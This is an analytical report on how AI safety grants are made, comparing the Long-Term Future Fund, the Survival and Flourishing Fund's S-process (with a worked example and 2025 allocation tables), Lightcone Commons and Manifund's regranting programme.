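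ACX also funds some of its earlier bets a second time. A previous grant helped pay for a safety study of lamps that kill airborne germs with far-ultraviolet light, and in 2025 a company that makes such lamps received $50,000. One of the people behind the company is a friend of Alexander's and a long-standing ACX evaluator, so an outside funder shared the cost. In its first round, in 2021, ACX paid a reader of the blog to begin policy work in Australia. That work became Good Ancestors Australia, which Alexander calls one of the country's most influential AI safety organisations, and which received $65,000 in 2025. Both cases look like seeding, although the later money came at least partly from the same small funder.

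### Who got the money

The best evidence for open applications is that they reached people whom larger funders did not. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, which at the time had no open call for technical AI safety research and one full-time grantmaker working on it. Habryka expected that most LTFF grantees who applied there would have waited many months or received a quick suggestion to try LTFF. The small overlap doesn't prove that a project would not have happened without the grant, since some applicants could have relied on savings, universities or other funders.

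The link to the larger funder was also weak in the other direction. Parikh said in 2023 that having a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped less than one might think. The foundation did not want to commit to evaluating good applications that LTFF couldn't afford, and the two were still working out how to share applications. Much of the seed-and-follow-on model depends on the second funder looking at what the first has found, but nothing guaranteed that Open Philanthropy would.

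Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, described two other effects of the design in a comment on Bergal's *Reflections*. The managers had a fair amount of power but little time or support, so they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. They could easily fund people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the related community around LessWrong, but were much more likely to miss promising outsiders. Evaluating a new organisation with a large budget also takes much longer than evaluating one person, so the managers drifted towards funding individuals and found it harder to make large grants to ambitious new groups.

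The fund's write-ups from late 2021 give her some support. Habryka approved $45,000 for an apprentice to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He admitted that he knew little about the apprentice, but he was keen for more people to work with Wentworth. Another grant, for $44,552, rested largely on a recommendation from a sister fund. Evan Hubinger had doubts about a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, partly because people without much background in effective altruism or AI safety might not stay in the field. He still gave it $305,000 because of its mentors.

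The grants lean clearly towards individuals by number, but less so by money. Hubinger, Bergal and Adam Gleave evaluated 23 of the published grants in that report, and three went to organisations. Those three received $605,000 of about $1.44 million, or 42%. One paid for a single software developer to work with a professor, and another went to an established campaign for a different voting system. The third, a fellowship, was the only sizeable new venture. This is a small sample, covering three evaluators over five months, but it fits Kagan's description.

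The same report includes a $250,000 grant, seven times the average, for one student's four-year biology degree in California. Bergal had a reference from a biosecurity researcher and partly relied on a website that ranks universities. In a few hours' work, she could not learn much about what someone's career would look like a decade later. She also worried that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the cause.

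Managers also steered money away from agendas that no longer needed it. In the 2023–24 payout report, Zhang and colleagues said they would judge applications in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, more strictly. Other funders and employers had taken an interest in the field, thanks partly to work by LTFF grantees. If small grants are meant to seed agendas, a small funder should move on at about this point.

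### The remedies on offer

Kagan wanted a full-time chair and managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. The fund's managers replied mainly to this proposal and said less about networks. Joel Becker, a regrantor at Manifund, argued that if the grants near the cut-off are all about equally good, mistakes among them matter little, so less expert evaluators should do. Bergal answered that weaker evaluators sometimes rejected proposals she thought excellent or overlooked reasons why a grant could turn out badly. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she read the whole application herself, which made the queue longer. Parikh added that some grants that seemed marginal to one manager looked actively harmful to a more experienced one, which would mean that mistakes near the cut-off can do serious harm.

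Sanjay, of the charity evaluator SoGive, described an alternative that SoGive had used in a grant round. Junior staff joined calls with applicants and wrote them up, and senior staff came in at key moments. Every applicant got feedback, and senior staff rarely wanted to revive an application that a junior had rejected. Parikh favoured creating junior positions but doubted that SoGive's approach would scale. By his recollection, SoGive had 26 applicants and about $300,000 to give, while LTFF received roughly 1,000 applications a year.

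Bergal listed several possible changes, including adding managers, sharing the second look among senior people, returning to rounds, and turning the fund into independent regrantors. She thought independent regranting might be easier for managers to sustain but would miss good applicants who came in through the form. The fund advertised for a full-time chair but later stopped considering candidates, and Parikh became chair while still running EA Funds. Zhang joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on LTFF.

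Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and assesses charity evaluators, examined the fund in the same period. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), one of the few outside judgements of the fund's process, found high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. Giving What We Can also gave LTFF half the budget of its new fund for reducing catastrophic risks.

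### Why the fund closed

Parikh and the other managers decided to step back in August 2026. Speaking only for himself, Parikh says that hardly anyone else made grants in AI safety when the fund started, but other funders now run large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and fieldbuilding. He also doubts that more hours of evaluation are what the field most lacks, even with billions of dollars possibly on the way from employees of AI companies. He thinks it matters more to notice important ideas that others have missed and to act on them quickly. The managers also had other work they found more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

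Parikh's remaining reason bears most directly on small, speculative grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds, carries the legal risk of every grant. Most grants were straightforward, but many of those that excited him most were harder because they went to individuals or companies, or to work close to policy advocacy. These took far more staff time, and he noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to suit CEA. He thinks CEA's choice was reasonable for a charity, but he no longer wanted to work under it. The grants he describes are typical of those that only a small funder is likely to make, and making them smaller doesn't reduce the difficulty.

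The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects (those aimed at the far future). They planned to spend most of this through Lightcone Commons, which had already imported many LTFF applications. They gave about $0.9 million to a successor at EA Funds. Parikh didn't want to lower the standard for grants just to use up the fund, and he thought donors had trusted particular people with their money.

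Habryka was both a manager of LTFF and the founder of the platform, so Lightcone waived its 5% fee on LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict. One reader replied that a bigger problem than fees is that, in such a small field, the money may go to friends and former colleagues of whoever allocates it. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if people admit it. Kagan had raised much the same problem three years earlier.

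### The Transformative AI Fund

Parikh argued against EA Funds handing LTFF's name to a new team because he thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of the people who ran it. If so, LTFF's successes are weak evidence that its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will do well, though EA Funds cites them in making the case for it.

The new fund still takes open applications but no longer relies on part-time staff. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, and in August EA Funds was hiring an associate to spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Parikh is an adviser. Kagan had asked for a similar arrangement in 2023. But two people are only slightly more than the 1.5 full-time equivalents Habryka counted at LTFF, so if as many applications arrive, each will get only a little more attention. Staff without a second job should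 still be easier to hold to a deadline.

In his closure post, Parikh agrees that dedicated staff help with processing many small grants, but he says full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own. These positions are compatible if speed matters most for small grants and depth matters most for unusual ones, but a fund for early and speculative work needs both speed and depth.

EA Funds expects few grants above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page puts the usual range at $10,000 to $150,000, well above the few thousand dollars that LTFF sometimes paid for a short project. The seed money would cover about 21 grants of LTFF's average size, or six of $150,000.

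The plan assumes, as EA Funds expects, that organisations will be scarcer than money. According to the launch post, the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants for individuals but much less to help anyone start an organisation. This helps explain why Parikh sees a field now crowded with funders while EA Funds sees a niche that needs many more. EA Funds also favours spending early. It cites Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its 2026 funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, a global health evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion in anticipation of larger sums later.

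The bet has two weak points. First, a $150,000 grant would cover only about ten weeks of the five-person team priced earlier at $750,000 a year, so a founder would need to look for more money almost at once. Second, the claim that reliable early money will bring out more founders is plausible but untested. EA Funds concedes that good founders are hard to find and claims only that it can make trying less costly. If capable founders are the real shortage, more first grants will mostly produce weaker organisations.

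EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause and size, and says donors should judge it by them. The totals are to include private grants, which would be an improvement on the later LTFF years. The launch post gives no target for reply times because the team did not want to publish numbers it couldn't yet stand behind. On 11 November 2026, EA Funds was still promising the first report before the end of the year.

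Giving What We Can has not extended its 2023 recommendation of LTFF to the new fund, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. It does see LTFF's managers giving up roughly $1 million they could have granted as a good sign, though Parikh's role as an adviser makes that endorsement less independent. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the new fund itself in early 2027, once there are grants to review.

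## The S-process: turning several evaluators' judgements into grants

At the Long-Term Future Fund, most decisions involved only one manager and a chair who checked the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has 6 to 12 people judge the same pool of applications and gives each influence over a share of the money. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the procedure. SFF calls it the S-process, short for "simulation process", because participants work in an app that simulates how much each applicant would get.

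### How a round works

SFF and its funder invite a panel of recommenders for each round. The recommenders rate their interest in each application and declare any conflicts of interest. The rest of the panel can vote to stop a member from judging a particular applicant.

Each recommender then enters a marginal value function for every project they want to support, a curve showing the value of each additional dollar. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would do no good and, optionally, how the curve bends in between. Recommenders read each other's notes, debate in a series of meetings and revise their curves. The app shows them which applications they disagree on most.

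The funder, usually Tallinn, enters a similar curve for each recommender after reading their notes or watching recordings of the discussions. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do if that person directed it. Recommenders therefore don't start with a fixed budget, and they learn only at the end how much money they have directed.

Software then distributes the money by "taking turns" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). It goes from one recommender to the next, each time spending about $1,000 of that person's money on whatever they value most at that point. Each step gives a project more money, which usually lowers the value that all the recommenders place on its next dollar. The funder can still change the amounts at the end and isn't obliged to follow the result.

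Only a recommender's comparisons between projects affect the grants. A recommender who doubled all their numbers would produce the same grants, so scoring every project high brings no extra influence.

### A worked example

Suppose two recommenders, A and B, have $100,000 each and the software moves $50,000 at a time. The figures are invented, and each is the value a recommender puts on giving a project its next $50,000.

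| Recommender and project | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on project X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| A on project Y | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B on project X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B on project Y | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| B on project Z | 8 | 3 | 0 |

A goes first and puts $50,000 into X, a grant A values at 10. B then puts $50,000 into Y, a grant B values at 9. On A's second turn, A values another $50,000 for X at 6 and a second $50,000 for Y at only 3, so A chooses X again. B values a second $50,000 for Y at 4 and a first $50,000 for Z at 8, so B chooses Z. X ends up with $100,000, and Y and Z with $50,000 each.

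If the software instead averaged the two sets of values and spent the $200,000 as one budget, a grant to Y would come first with an average of 7, followed by X with 5.5, Z with 4 and a second grant to Y with 3.5. Y would then get $100,000, because both recommenders like it, and X would get only $50,000.

The gap widens with a larger panel. If one of six recommenders values a project at 10 and the others at 0, its average is below 2, and it loses to a project that everybody rates 2. When recommenders take turns, the one enthusiast funds it. SFF says in its 2025 results that it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the grants do not represent the panel's average opinion.

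Taking turns also tempts recommenders to hide their preferences. Suppose A actually values the first $50,000 for Y at 11, more than anything else. If A enters 11, A pays for Y and then X, while B pays for Z and then tops up Y. A values that outcome at 24. If A instead enters the 5 in the table, B pays for Y, A spends everything on X, and A values the outcome at 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, concedes that recommenders can game the system a little, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. He credits SFF with an unusually good culture of not trying. Such a culture is a less certain protection than a rule and would be harder to maintain among strangers.

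### Projects that need all their money at once

The example assumes that each further $50,000 does less good than the one before. Now suppose A has $150,000 and likes a project W that needs three people from the start, so A values W's three steps at 0, 0 and 30. A rule that compares only the next step of each project never funds W, because W's first step is worth 0. It spends A's money on two steps of X and one of Y, for a total of 21, although funding W would have been worth 30.

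A can't enter those numbers in the version of the software its developers have described. The app requires every curve to stay level or fall, so it can't express S-shaped returns directly. A could instead enter a flat curve for W, with a value of 10 for each step. This adds up to the right total but only ties with X's first step. If the tie goes to X, A pays $50,000 for X and $100,000 for W, which then can't begin, and the outcome is worth 10.

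A could raise W's curve slightly above 10, and the software would fund it in full. But this works only if A has $150,000, and recommenders don't know their budgets until the end. With $100,000, the same curve would send all the money to W, which would be left unfinished and achieve nothing, whereas X would have given A 16.

People can fix such cases by hand: recommenders can warn one another in a meeting that a project would be useless if half-funded, and the funder can round a grant up or drop it. The problem is also milder for many of SFF's recipients, because an organisation with staff and other donors is usually past its threshold already, and a falling curve describes it reasonably well. The curve is a poor fit for groups that don't exist yet, which are the kind of project seed grants are meant to fund.

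### What the 2025 round produced

In 2025, SFF divided its twelve recommenders into three tracks. Six sat on the Main Track, three on the Fairness Track, which covers ways AI could help people with little power, and three on the Freedom Track, which covers the risk of AI concentrating authority in governments or companies. Applicants could flag their project for either special track, but recommenders on every track could fund any eligible application. According to SFF, recommenders crossed between tracks so often that the tracks became less meaningful.

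SFF also added a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It scales all twelve sets of curves so that each person has equal influence, averages them, and uses the result to allocate its share of the money. This applies the averaging rule from the example to a tenth of the budget.

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | SFF's forecast | Recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
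| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | none | $3.58 million | |

The three people on the Freedom Track directed almost as much money as the six on the Main Track, and more than three times the upper end of their forecast. The funder's trust in each recommender evidently matters as much as what the recommenders think of the projects.

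The S-process turned away few applicants in 2025. It considered about 120 proposals, and 88 of them appear in the published table. Most rejections had come earlier, because an application normally needs a small, quick speculation grant to enter the round. The recommenders mainly decide how much each remaining applicant gets.

Of the 88 entries, 30 got all their money from a single track: 17 from Freedom, 10 from Main and 3 from Fairness. Their median was about $100,000, compared with about $350,000 for the other 58. Another 16 got at least 90% of their money from one track. Together, these 46 entries account for $14.5 million, or 42% of the total.

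A few recipients show the range, in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureBio | 754 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 754 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |

The Freedom Track accounted for 97% of the recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, mostly as a pledge to match outside donations. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, got almost three-quarters of its money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which suggests that many recommenders liked it fairly well but few made it a top choice. Without the averaging, FAR.AI would have lost most of that money unless someone else had provided it.

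These figures show who funded each project, not everyone who wanted it funded. In the worked example, A valued Y at 5 but gave it nothing because B had already funded it. The Main Track's $46,000 for MIRI could mean that its recommenders thought little of MIRI, or that they saw the Freedom Track filling the gap and spent their money elsewhere. We also can't tell whether a project funded by a single track had one supporter or several, because SFF doesn't publish what each recommender funded. So 30 is an upper limit on the number of entries that would have received nothing if one track had not existed.

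Nobody on the panel can veto a grant, but recommenders can publicly disendorse one, and SFF marks such grants with asterisks. The company Ovelle Bio drew at least two disendorsements and still received a recommendation of $667,000, mostly from the Main Track.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the extra grants that would have resulted from the same curves if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger, leaving out very small ones. The first $5 million would have gone to 50 recipients, at an average of just under $100,000 each. With $15 million, only four recipients would have been entirely new, sharing about $1.4 million. Nearly all the rest of the money would have gone to organisations, or their host charities, that were already on the list.

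An algorithm behaves this way when every curve falls, because it keeps evening out the value of the next dollar. Established groups can still do well. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, would have received another $1.21 million on top of its $548,000. But the calculation doesn't identify projects for which an extra $100,000 would be useless and an extra $1 million transformative.

### The 2026 round and its critics

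The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to give away $20–40 million in 2026. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, such as research on raising human intelligence. Each new round had its own recommenders and $2–4 million. SFF expected to announce the main round in September and the others by the end of November.

Two recommenders published criticisms while the main round was still under way. Mowshowitz, taking part for the fourth time, reported better tools, more money and much better applicants than in earlier years. He would have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had available. But he had to deal with over 200 applications, and he writes that "the process was clearly breaking down." SFF suggests that recommenders spend 30 hours. He has always spent more, sometimes several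 times as much, and felt short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants. He particularly disliked having to work on every application in several short sessions. His overall view of SFF remains positive.

The other critic, Zach, was a first-time recommender. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), he says he was asked to score his interest in 150–200 applications in one hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The applications were so long that he thinks he read none in full, and recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

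Zach adds that some of his colleagues drew curves that did not match their own opinions. One experienced recommender's curves gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. When Zach objected, this person changed the curves so that some applicants could use more. A recommender from the round who thought Zach might mean them replied that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of his post. A mistake like this limits the size of grants even though nobody has decided that large grants are a bad idea.

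Zach also complains that SFF announces decisions only once a year, five months after the deadline, and that neither applicants nor recommenders can predict the amounts. He thinks recommenders pay too little attention to how soon an applicant will run out of money and to whether a larger funder would have funded the work anyway. He still guesses that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget, and he considers the fund a substantial net benefit.

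Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that operates SFF, corrected several details. He said recommenders had to skim all 200 or so proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could divide up the detailed work in the app. The number of proposals had risen from about 120 the year before, but the required work had not otherwise changed. He also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract low-effort applications that compete for attention with serious ones.

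His corrections do little to answer the complaint about time. If a recommender spent all 30 hours on those 50 proposals and attended no meetings, each proposal would get 36 minutes. In 2025 the twelve recommenders, at 30 hours each, would have directed about $95,000 per hour. The LTFF's managers gave away roughly $3,000 an hour in 2022–23, on Habryka's estimate of their staffing. Even if SFF's recommenders worked three times as long as asked, they directed money about ten times as fast as the LTFF's managers. Much of that difference is because SFF's grants were larger and some applicants had been through the process before. Still, at that pace recommenders have little time to find out whether a new group is below its threshold.

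### Lightcone Commons

Habryka built Lightcone Commons on the same principle, but opened it to any number of funders and removed several features that recommenders complained about. Recommenders, whom he calls evaluators, can skip meetings and ignore applications outside their field. Applications don't need a speculation grant first, and there are no tracks.

*Lightcone Commons* describes funding orders instead of curves. An evaluator lists the order in which they would spend money if they were the only funder, adding each project once the ones above it are no longer better. A funder can write the same kind of list, with evaluators on it as well as projects. If the funder's budget changes, the software moves further down the list or stops earlier.

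When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $2 million in the round and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays about $66,700 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $33,300. The smaller funder then covers the remaining $50,000 alone. Each therefore pays less for a shared project than they would alone, and Habryka advises evaluators to list far more projects than their expected budgets would cover.

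Donors who share costs can fund projects that need more than any one of them has. Ten donors with $100,000 each can together support a team that none of them could support alone, if enough of them rank it highly. But a project can still get only part of the sum it needs, because an evaluator can put a $150,000 block for it at the top of the list and run out of money after $100,000. Every funder has to approve the final grants, so they have a chance to notice the shortfall.

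Funders don't commit money in advance. Once they lock in their amounts they have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar anyone who misses the deadline from later rounds. Tentative pledges for the first round came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. More than 60% of the pledged money therefore came from two people who were already among the field's largest donors.

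Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and Lightcone charges another 3%, with discounts for large funders. On $20 million, that is $400,000 for the evaluators and $600,000 for the platform. SFF's recommenders were short of time, and paying evaluators gives them a reason to set it aside. It also rewards them for pleasing funders, since evaluators earn nothing if no funder follows their recommendations.

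Letting evaluators ignore applications also has a drawback, because an unusual proposal may never interest any of them. At SFF, at least one recommender has historically looked into each application in a round. On the Commons, Lightcone's staff read each application, give it star ratings and tag it by topic. One reader asked whether the staff would in effect become a first panel of judges whose tastes would decide what evaluators saw.

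Mowshowitz planned to use that freedom to leave out anything beyond his main interests. He also worries that a large amount of new money, especially from employees who can sell shares in AI companies, could distort his and other evaluators' thinking. This hasn't happened to him at SFF.

Habryka expected applicants to wait about two months for a decision after the first round, and hopes that monthly rounds will later cut this to two or three weeks. There appears to be no public breakdown like SFF's 2025 table yet for the Commons' first round or SFF's own 2026 rounds, so it is too early to tell whether splitting the cost among funders produces larger grants or just more of them.

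### How often the same people decide

Funding projects that only one recommender strongly favours works best when the recommenders differ in their judgements. Suppose each of twelve recommenders independently has a 20% chance of seeing the merit in a good but odd project. The chance that at least one of them does is 93%, while the chance that a majority does is less than 1%. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful project, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. The main safeguards against funding such projects are discussion among recommenders and the funder's final say.

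In practice, panels overlap from one round to the next. According to a reply to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), an essay comparing the S-process with ordinary foundations, a panel of 6 to 12 has 3 to 6 returning recommenders. Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson, three of the six recommenders named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), served again in 2025. Another of the six, Scott Alexander, runs ACX Grants, and Habryka would like him as an evaluator on the Commons.

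Some evaluators have worked for more than one funder. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists both Habryka and Mowshowitz as recommenders. Habryka has also helped manage the LTFF and worked on grants for the ARM Fund, which is directed by Parikh, the LTFF's last head. At least four of the seven confirmed evaluators for the Commons' first round had already judged applications for another of these funders: Habryka, Parikh, Mowshowitz and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who sat on SFF's Main Track in 2025.

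An applicant who approaches the LTFF, SFF and the Commons may thus be asking some of the same people three times. If half of a twelve-person panel has already passed over an unusual project and won't reconsider, the chance of finding a new enthusiast falls from 93% to 74%. But returning judges can remember what an applicant promised last year, and they already know the process, as Mowshowitz did in 2026.

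The judges also run organisations that apply for the money. The Main Track recommended $1.25 million for Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025. Habryka now operates the Commons, ranks projects on it and selects the other evaluators, except those a funder brings in. In 2025, Soares's track allocated only 3% of its recommended funding to his organisation, MIRI, which is some evidence against favouritism.

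### Choosing among applications or starting an agenda

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises a different problem, which better software wouldn't solve. Recommenders may not be there next year, and applicants can't tell how much weight to give their advice. A foundation's permanent staff can follow a grantee for years, make a grant conditional on a change of plan, and tell the grantee roughly what to expect next time. Habryka replied that foundations have a worse problem, because their staff share a reputation and present a united front to the donor, while evaluators on an S-process panel have reason to criticise one another in front of the donor. He also thinks an S-process can do much better than Coefficient Giving at institutional knowledge, though he calls this largely unproven.

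One commenter added that recommenders hired for three months can't do what the Rockefeller Foundation did for molecular biology. In another commenter's account, the foundation more or less decided that the field should exist, then recruited and paid people to work in it. Recommenders mostly choose among the applications they receive. They can invite people to apply, but they can't promise anyone money because they don't know their own budgets.

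The second commenter, who had tried to find and recruit projects in reproductive genetics, reported that each grant took at least days, and more often weeks or months. Much of this effort could be wasted without assurance that somebody would fund a good candidate. Some readers thought that people with a small budget of their own could fill part of the gap. The commenter partly agreed, but such budgets tend to pay for grants of tens of thousands of dollars, and biology projects often need hundreds of thousands.

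## Regranting: budgets handed to individuals

Every year since 2023, Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety in which individuals decide alone how to spend a donor's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a version of regranting to feed its grant rounds, and Lightcone Commons has built a version into its platform.

### How a regrant happens

Donors give money to Manifund, a registered US charity, and decide how to divide it. They can support the whole pool of regrantors, add to the budgets of particular people or nominate new regrantors. Manifund (2025) asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs.

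A regrantor may approach someone they know, or pick a proposal from Manifund's website, where anyone can post one. They choose an amount and write a public explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, and pay the recipient. The staff can veto any grant, though Manifund says it strongly defers to its regrantors' judgement. Regrantors may fund their own projects, but the staff check these grants more closely.

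When a project is urgent, Manifund can get money into the recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Half of applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) heard back within 29 days. Manifund also publishes every recipient, amount and regrantor, so people who need privacy have to apply elsewhere. The LTFF left more and more of its grants unreported.

Manifund took the idea of regranting from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Manifund, the Future Fund spent about $100 million over six months in 2022, fifty times what Manifund had for its own first six months, though it is unclear whether that figure covers only regrants. The Future Fund paid its regrantors, but Manifund suspected that this had created bad incentives and looked bad, so it started with volunteers. In a 2022 review, the Future Fund called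 regranting very promising as a way to find new people and projects. That assessment comes from the people who ran the programme and is based on only a few months' experience, and the fund ended when FTX collapsed later that year.

### How the money divides

| Period | Regrantors | Money | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 launch | 14 | about $2 million planned | $50,000–400,000 |
| Spring 2025 to mid-2026 | 13 | $2.0 million given | $100,000 or more |
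| 2026, minimum plan | 10–15 | $2 million | $100,000 to start |
| 2026, larger plan | 35 | $5 million | $50,000 or $200,000 to start |

A week after the programme's 2023 launch, Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)* reported 15 applications from would-be regrantors but fewer grants and dollars than the organisers had hoped. Three regrantors then jointly made a $310,000 grant to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It was the programme's largest grant at that point, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023).

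Manifund aims for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. In the 2025 cycle, 86 of the 146 grants fell in that range and 54 were smaller. The six larger grants made up about a third of the money.

Adding up Manifund's list of those 146 grants shows that three regrantors spent half of the $2 million. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave about $450,000. Joel Becker, then at METR, gave $351,000, and Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, gave $215,000. Nine others gave between about $83,000 and $168,000 each. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 made none of the listed grants. A commenter had warned at the 2023 launch that regrantors might not spend their budgets, because finding good projects is hard work.

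The regrantors also differ in how thinly they spread their money. Kidd made 38 grants averaging about $5,600, many of which paid for someone to attend a conference or added to what others had given. Becker made 11, averaging $32,000. Supporting the programme as a whole funds a mixture of these approaches, so donors who care about grant size have to choose which regrantor to support.

### The case for individual budgets

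Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The reasoning is that a professional with $10 million funds the best projects first and ends with ones that barely pass. Someone who works in one corner of the field may know of one or two better projects there, even if they are a worse judge on average. So a donor could gain by dividing the last part of the professional's budget among several such people.

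Local knowledge makes this plausible. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was the main funder of the $143,200 that started the research group Timaeus, and he had already mentored one of its founders at MATS. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting. A panel that had only the proposal would have known much less about the applicant.

A regrantor can also act without persuading colleagues, which makes unusual projects easier to fund. Regrantors can offer money to people who haven't asked for it, while the LTFF and SFF mostly wait for applications. Manifund says its model is easy to expand because giving another expert a budget is simpler than hiring and training foundation staff. It expects each regrantor to work only about five hours a month, alongside a regular job.

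The argument about the first $100,000 doesn't apply to anyone's second or third, though. If people's best ideas run out quickly, a donor should back many regrantors with small budgets, but those budgets will be too small if good projects need several hundred thousand dollars each.

### Joel Becker's first months

Becker's early experience supports both sides of that dilemma. In the second half of 2023 he had about $50,000 and made eight grants of $1,500 to $17,550. The largest went to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Others paid for an explainer on a Chinese cybersecurity agency and a project linking neuroscience to the study of neural networks.

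His unusually large professional network, built partly while running a selective fellowship, mattered little, though he had expected it to be his advantage. Only one grant came from asking contacts for recommendations, and only one from something he knew privately. He thought that leads come mostly from conversations in person, of which he had few that year, and that people are not in the habit of looking out for things to fund. His $50,000 budget was also too small to attract the most interesting tips, such as a suggestion that a talented friend should start an organisation.

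Becker considered the one grant he based on private knowledge by far his best. Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, wanted little more than a desk and access to AI models for his experiments, and was unsure whether to ask for those. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of his work, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Three of Becker's eight recipients asked for funding only because he prompted them. An open application process cannot reach people who need such prompting, however well its managers judge the applications they receive.

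Becker estimated that the work took about 59 hours, not counting extra time he spent because he enjoyed it. That is seven hours per grant and roughly $860 granted per hour, compared with $3,000 for the LTFF's managers and $95,000 for SFF's recommenders on the estimates given earlier. His volunteer hours cost the donor nothing, but he was clearly able to look harder at each project than the other funders' evaluators were.

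He also thought his returns fell sharply after the first $10,000 or so, even if the later grants were still worth making. Once he had funded Long, a donor was relying on his taste rather than any special knowledge. Yet he could also name larger grants, worth over $200,000 in total, that he would have made with a bigger budget. Both can be true if good small grants run out quickly and the large ones are out of reach on a $50,000 budget.

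Others were more optimistic. One of Manifund's organisers thought that most regrantors with $50,000 could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well. Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor, put his own figure above $500,000. He said larger budgets would let people fund a project completely, whereas now they often put in $1,000 or $2,000 to signal interest and hope that others will follow. Becker did make larger grants when he had more money in the 2025 cycle, including $150,000 in bridge funding for Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney.

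Becker doubted that regrantors as a group were finding enough new opportunities. By his count, more than 30% of Manifund's early money had gone to MATS, Apollo and the LTFF, which he did not think especially needed a regrantor. The 2025 cycle has a similar pattern, with about $500,000, a quarter of the total, going to Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in the same year. In its guidance, Manifund asks for regrants that are "local, small & fast", and suggests that an organisation that has raised over $1 million should already be on larger funders' radar. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, but noted that it was not the kind of grant he had wanted to make.

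### Mistakes, rejects and friends

Manifund checks that a grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, so nobody but the regrantor has to agree that it is a good idea. At the 2023 launch, a commenter who had served on the LTFF said he preferred its practice of averaging several people's votes. Manifund replied that voting made sense for large grants, perhaps those above $100,000, but that speed mattered more for those below $20,000.

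The largest grants usually have more than one backer. In the 2025 cycle, 25 of 88 projects drew money from at least two regrantors, and these projects received almost two-thirds of the total. The other 63 averaged about $11,000 each, so a mistake on one of them usually wastes little money. But a second backer is a weaker check than it seems, because regrantors sometimes follow one another. Becker noticed colleagues deferring to his reasoning, and Hubinger's endorsement of Timaeus prompted two other regrantors to add money, which Manifund reports with approval. Public explanations can help, but Manifund's list shows none for 6 of the 25 contributions to the cycle's eight largest projects, including one of $30,000.

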